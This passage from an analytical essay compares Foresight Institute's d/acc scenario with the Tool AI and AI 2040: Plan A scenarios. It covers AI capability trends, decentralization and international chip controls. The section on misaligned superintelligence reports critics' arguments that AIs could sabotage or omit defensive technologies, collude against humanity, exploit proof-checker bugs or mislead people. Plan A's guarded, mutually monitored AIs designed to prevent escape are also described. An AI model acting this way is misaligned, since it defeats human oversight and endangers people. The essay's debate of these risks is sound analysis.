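All of this has to happen while AI improves quickly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When Buterin responded to AI 2027, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and he noted that on this trend AI could work alone for the equivalent of a human career in the mid-2030s. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6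 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, so models on the faster trend would reach that horizon around the middle of 2030, five years before the d/acc scenario ends.

The trend may not continue, and METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast anyone could build a weapon or a vaccine factory. It also doesn't favor either side, since defenders can use the same models. But defenders could fall behind because much of their work is physical. If a city took three years to fit its buildings with air filters and the trend held, the time horizon would double ten times before the city finished, a roughly thousandfold increase.

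### Safety without universal surveillance

Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, made a broader case for decentralization in *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Her first worry is value lock-in. She thinks societies have made moral progress because different groups tried different ways of living and learned from each other. A single actor with stable control of the world could end that process, and nobody is likely to choose the right values on the first try.

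She also thinks that the more people examine a technology, the more of its dangers they will find. She says AI companies discovered some of their products' biggest flaws only after release. This argument works best when the developer can still fix the product. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall the copies if users discover that it helps people make pathogens.

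Duettmann's technical example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its builders divided it into parts, gave each part only the access it needs, and proved that it is secure. It then withstood a team of attackers in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Critical infrastructure built this way would be easier to check, and a break-in would spread less easily. When the host asked whether developers could divide modern AI systems into parts in the same way, Duettmann said she didn't know. The method may therefore protect a power station from an AI without making the AI more trustworthy.

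Duettmann acknowledges that AI may let many more people develop technologies that could destroy civilization, and more cheaply. She says humanity has so far "muddled through", and that nobody knows whether AI will favor offense in the short run.

The host suggested an international body with power over only a few extreme risks, such as new weapons and self-improving AI. Duettmann replied that such a body would attract people who want power, give outsiders one target to threaten, and gradually expand its own powers. If the United States seemed about to create it, China or Russia might have a reason to strike first. She also asked how it would detect forbidden work without watching everyone. The host thought watching the largest training facilities might be enough.

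She prefers that many companies and governments agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop, and then check on one another. Cryptography would let a company prove that its model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. Her precedent is ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency that kept telephone data encrypted and let an analyst see it only when something in it set off an alarm. The agency dropped the prototype. But ThinThread still collected people's data, and someone had to decide what would set off the alarm.

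The host then raised the main weakness in Duettmann's plan. A company can prove things about the model it presents, but it has no known way to prove that it isn't secretly training another one. Duettmann agreed that this technical problem is unsolved, but she thinks partial checks would still build enough trust for rivals to cooperate further. That is plausible for large companies, which have reputations and visible data centers. Partial checks don't help with a small group that never joins the agreement. Against such a group, a decentralized world would have to rely mostly on its filters, vaccines and secure software, and the case for surveillance gets stronger as those defenses get weaker.

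### The size of the lead

Buterin's defenses also require that the second-strongest AI is not far behind the strongest. Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead is probably too much, because the stronger AI could invent a strategy its rivals had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the fastest period of progress. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders who were six months behind would still have time.

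How far open-weight models trail closed ones is a rough measure of the current gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI (2026) found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

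Judging by these figures, nobody appears to have pulled decisively ahead in publicly available models. The figures don't cover companies' private models, which could be further ahead, or computing power. A town with an excellent open-weight model and a hundred chips can't run as many copies as a company with a million chips.

The same gap in months also matters more when progress is faster. At the 2025 pace, a model six and a half months ahead would have had a time horizon about twice as long as its rival's. At METR's new pace, the horizon would be about three and a half times as long, assuming both models follow the same trend.

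A small gap between the best closed models and downloadable ones helps keep power balanced, but it gives defenders less time. A company can monitor users of a closed model and ban those who misuse it, but nobody can do that once a downloadable model has similar abilities. On Epoch AI's estimate, defenders have six or seven months before downloadable models catch up in cybersecurity. Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, although many of the reports were recent. Giving defenders more time would mean a longer lead for the companies with the best models, which d/acc is supposed to prevent.

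In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin is more worried about the long lead. He still favors slowing superintelligence, research to make AI behave well, and transparency rules for AI companies. But he thinks hostility to open-source AI and an American race to beat China both become more dangerous, because each could leave one actor without rivals able to resist it. He supports public AI projects that spread capabilities more widely, but he doesn't think advancing the most capable AI is good just because the result is open source. Kokotajlo agrees with him about open source and about the danger of assuming that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make it safe.

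### Defense against a misaligned superintelligence

A human attacker uses AI as a tool, and defenders can use similar tools that they trust. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, is a different problem if it is far more capable than any person. Some defenses would still work, since an air filter removes a virus no matter who or what released it. But people would probably rely on AI to design and run many of the others.

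Buterin's defenses against such an AI depend on three conditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that the AI doesn't control, the AI must be unable to hack every region's defenses at once, and it must not control what people read so completely that nobody tries to resist. He thinks all three are achievable if people make the right choices over the next few years.

His critics think the AI could undermine those choices from the start. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected under Kokotajlo's post that in AI 2027 all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and that these AIs would develop any new defensive technology and could build it badly or not at all. A thousand AI companies might not help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo added that the AIs could make a show of funding plenty of d/acc projects while leaving out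 the ones that would stop them.

Davidson suggested that a company could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defenses, asking human experts for their own 50, and treating any good idea the AI had missed as evidence against it. He admitted a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo doubted the test would work anyway, because people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or just a different judgment.

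They also disagreed about whether several misaligned AIs would balance each other. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expects the AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide what they gain. Davidson thinks one might betray the others in exchange for a share of the world's resources. He argues that humans' promises would be more credible than the other AIs' because people have courts and laws. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence.

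Machine-checked proofs may be the best kind of output to accept from an untrusted AI, because they can be checked regardless of who wrote them. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what it had proved. Using several independently written checkers would reduce the risk from bugs. Misunderstanding is harder to prevent, because someone still has to notice a guarantee's limits, such as that it applies only up to 64 megabytes.

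Kokotajlo accepts that real events would be messier than AI 2027 and that good defenses could prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he doesn't think they would win the war that followed. He argues that France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He challenged Buterin to write a scenario, running to about 2035, in which misaligned AIs have won the trust of political leaders and still fail to take over. Foresight Institute's d/acc scenario came out a month later and also runs to 2035, but it includes no such AIs.

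## Reception and comparison with other hopeful scenarios

Few people outside the project discussed the scenario in public, so omissions like this one drew little criticism. Foresight Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum scored 44 points in readers' votes and received four comments, two of them from the project. The other two appear to come from one reader, whose objections about batteries, container farms and scientific careers mostly concern costs and practicality. Nobody in the thread asked whether defensive technology could keep people safe as AI improves, which is the central claim of d/acc.

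Erkers discussed both scenarios in September 2025 in an hour-long interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. About twelve minutes covered each scenario, and another five covered ways of combining the two futures. Half of the time on d/acc was about the trade-offs of decentralization. Existential Hope also recorded its own episode with Anthony Aguirre, of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, to test whether the Tool AI scenario was plausible. The Big Think article is about Buterin's idea and not the scenario, although it quotes a contributor to each report.

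Most of this attention came from people connected to the project. Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI scenario, while Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute and Deger Turan of Metaculus contributed to the d/acc one. They may still be good critics, but Foresight Institute had asked outsiders to stress-test the work, and few seem to have done so. Existential Hope followed up in 2026 with a worldbuilding challenge, described on Foresight Institute's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page, that offered $10,000 in prizes for other people's hopeful AI futures.

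### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines many people's probability estimates into one forecast. The $5,000 prize for comments on the project's milestone questions was for eight people. Rewarding comments made sense because in 2025 nobody could yet tell whose forecasts about 2030 were accurate. The competition closed in November 2025, but according to Foresight Institute the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030.

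Two questions on the site match the d/acc scenario closely and probably belong to the series. One is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. "Microgrid as a Service" (MaaS) market exceed $1.5 billion*, with a deadline of 2030. Under this model, a company builds and runs a microgrid and the customer pays for the service, so a hospital or a town can have backup power without buying the equipment. In August 2026, 63 forecasters together gave this a 75% chance. The reasons listed in favor were the market's accelerating growth and energy's new importance as a political topic.

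A high number would support the scenario's claim that microgrids can pay for themselves. But Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, so a $1.5 billion market would be about 0.3% of that, and the country would still be far from running on distributed energy. The customers might also be data centers and military bases, and one large company might own all the equipment. A low number would count against the business model but not necessarily against d/acc, because a neighborhood that bought its own battery would add nothing to this market.

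The other Metaculus question is whether a unified digital identity protocol will enable interaction with financial, legal and civic systems before January 1, 2031. With such a protocol, a resident might use one digital credential to open a bank account, sign a lease and vote on the town budget. In August 2026, the forecast was 25%, from 76 forecasters. That is low for something that would be very useful for the scenario's bottom-up coordination, though the scenario runs for four more years after the deadline.

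A high number here could mislead more seriously, because the question could resolve as "yes" even if a government built a single identity system that let officials track each person across banking and voting. The result would count in favor of d/acc only if the system also protected privacy, for example with zero-knowledge proofs.

If the two events were independent, the forecasts would imply about a 19% chance that both happen. This isn't an estimate of the scenario's likelihood, because many other things would have to go right, and the world could become more decentralized without either event. A related Metaculus question, on whether the science funding agencies NIH and NSF will require researchers to report their use of AI before 2035, is even less informative about d/acc. Its 77% forecast fits almost any future in which scientists use AI and governments still fund them.

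A forecast from outside the series may matter more. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had made forecasts, roughly 25 times as many as on either d/acc question. If the median is right, AGI will arrive when a d/acc world has only its first pieces in place, ten months after the microgrid deadline and less than two months before the identity deadline.

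### Tool AI and who would have to hold back

In the companion scenario, developers choose to build tools, many of which do only one kind of work. For example, a tool might design a hundred candidate drugs, and a chemist would choose which to make. Petrini and Erkers explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI without anyone building AGI.

In the d/acc scenario, a town can install a microgrid or a laboratory can publish a vaccine design without waiting for anyone else, and each step helps a little. The Tool AI scenario needs restraint from every company able to build AGI, because it fails if even one of them goes ahead. The temptation to do so is strong, since customers will usually pay more for a system that finishes a job than for one that stops to ask. METR finds that models can complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests that developers are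 moving away from the Tool AI path.

Governments also do more in the Tool AI scenario. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens, according to a passage quoted by the forum commenter. The commenter thinks this is very important because people who lose their wages could keep an income and some influence as owners of capital. Poverty remains a problem in the scenario, but the commenter expects that as AI takes over knowledge work, demand for physical work will lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots can do nearly all of it. A fund like this could also help narrow the d/acc scenario's divide between "resilient" and "brittle" communities, because its dividends would reach poor towns that can't earn enough from their batteries.

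According to the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. This surprised a commenter who had run two surveys with very different results. A ban on AI agents had little support among respondents on LessWrong and received one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter added that the surveys implied the ban would be permanent, and that a temporary one might have received more support.

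Foresight Institute's team replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society adapt to the tools and prepare for AGI, which people could still develop later. The team conceded that the experts might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever".

The two results are compatible, partly because the questions were different. Someone can hope that companies build tools and still oppose a ban on agents, perhaps because it would be impossible to enforce. Neither result is strong evidence of what people in general want, since the project chose whom to interview, and 39 forum users are a small group with unusual views about AI. The reply makes the Tool AI scenario less of an alternative to AGI than it first appears. If Tool AI is a stage, somebody has to decide when society is ready for the next one, and companies that expect to build AGI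 eventually have a reason to keep preparing for it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026 and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. The d/acc scenario instead describes what many small groups could build.

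Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement works. The two countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to check that the other is complying. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. Then they trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centers, and move them to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips.

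AI companies keep training models at these sites, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies pause when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and inspectors keep these AIs from escaping, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The data connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on making a more powerful system trustworthy. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the result, they give AIs the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

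In Plan A, AGI arrives under guard at about the time the d/acc scenario ends. Plan A's annual dividend to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. The economic gains in the d/acc scenario, such as income from selling stored electricity, are modest by comparison.

Plan A's most generous assumption is that American leaders make only good decisions. It assumes this because the scenario is meant to show the best available course, but it has other countries follow their own interests. China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Alexander points out that such agreements often fail. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

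A country might also cheat by hiding the remaining 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal also becomes harder to enforce as technology improves, because inspecting the largest data centers is no longer enough once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

A commenter under the announcement thought this could happen suddenly if researchers published a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and wanted legal limits on what researchers may share. Others replied that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and that Plan A already includes measures to slow it. A Plan A co-author also worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments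 knew of such a method, each could use it secretly and nobody outside would know enough to object, a problem that supporters of d/acc would recognize.

### Whether d/acc could be combined with either

The d/acc and Tool AI scenarios are compatible in everyday uses, since software that forecasts electricity demand or looks for flaws in code doesn't need goals of its own. Buterin also favors tools. According to Big Think, he wrote in August 2025, the month Foresight Institute published the scenarios, that he was frustrated by attempts to make AI as "agentic" as possible and that more human control improves both results and safety. His liability proposal would push companies in the same direction.

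The d/acc and Tool AI scenarios are hard to combine where d/acc relies on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a capable model can write a short program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it run commands, which turns the tool into an agent. People who want both futures would have to restrict the strongest open models or accept that some users will build agents. Accepting this seems closer to d/acc, but then Tool AI would only describe what most people use, and the defenses would have to work against the agents that others build.

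Plan A seems further from d/acc because it gives two governments control over nearly all advanced chips. Yet it resembles the brief emergency pause in Buterin's second essay, which also depends on knowing where the hardware is. Unlike that pause, Plan A would last over a decade, and its inspectors would see what the chips were being used for.

Plan A would give d/acc more time. Ten more years would be enough to fit many buildings with air filters and replace much of the insecure software in power grids. In return, countries with these defenses would suffer less if Plan A's agreement collapsed or a hidden project produced a biological weapon.

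Decentralization would only partly survive under Plan A. Everyone could use the best AIs, but the models would stay in inspected data centers, so a town could not run its own copy. Governments would also restrict the fastest-growing industries to closely monitored zones. Households could still own batteries, air testers and small models that run on their own devices. Duettmann's objection that a central authority attracts people who want power would still apply, although two rival governments watching each other are harder for one group to capture than a single world body.

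The handover in 2040 is harder to reconcile with d/acc. Supporters of d/acc distrust any center that everyone must rely on, and AIs with the final say over nuclear weapons would be such a center. If people had misjudged those AIs, no local authority could overrule them. A d/acc supporter could reasonably back Plan A's limits on chips in the 2030s but oppose the handover.
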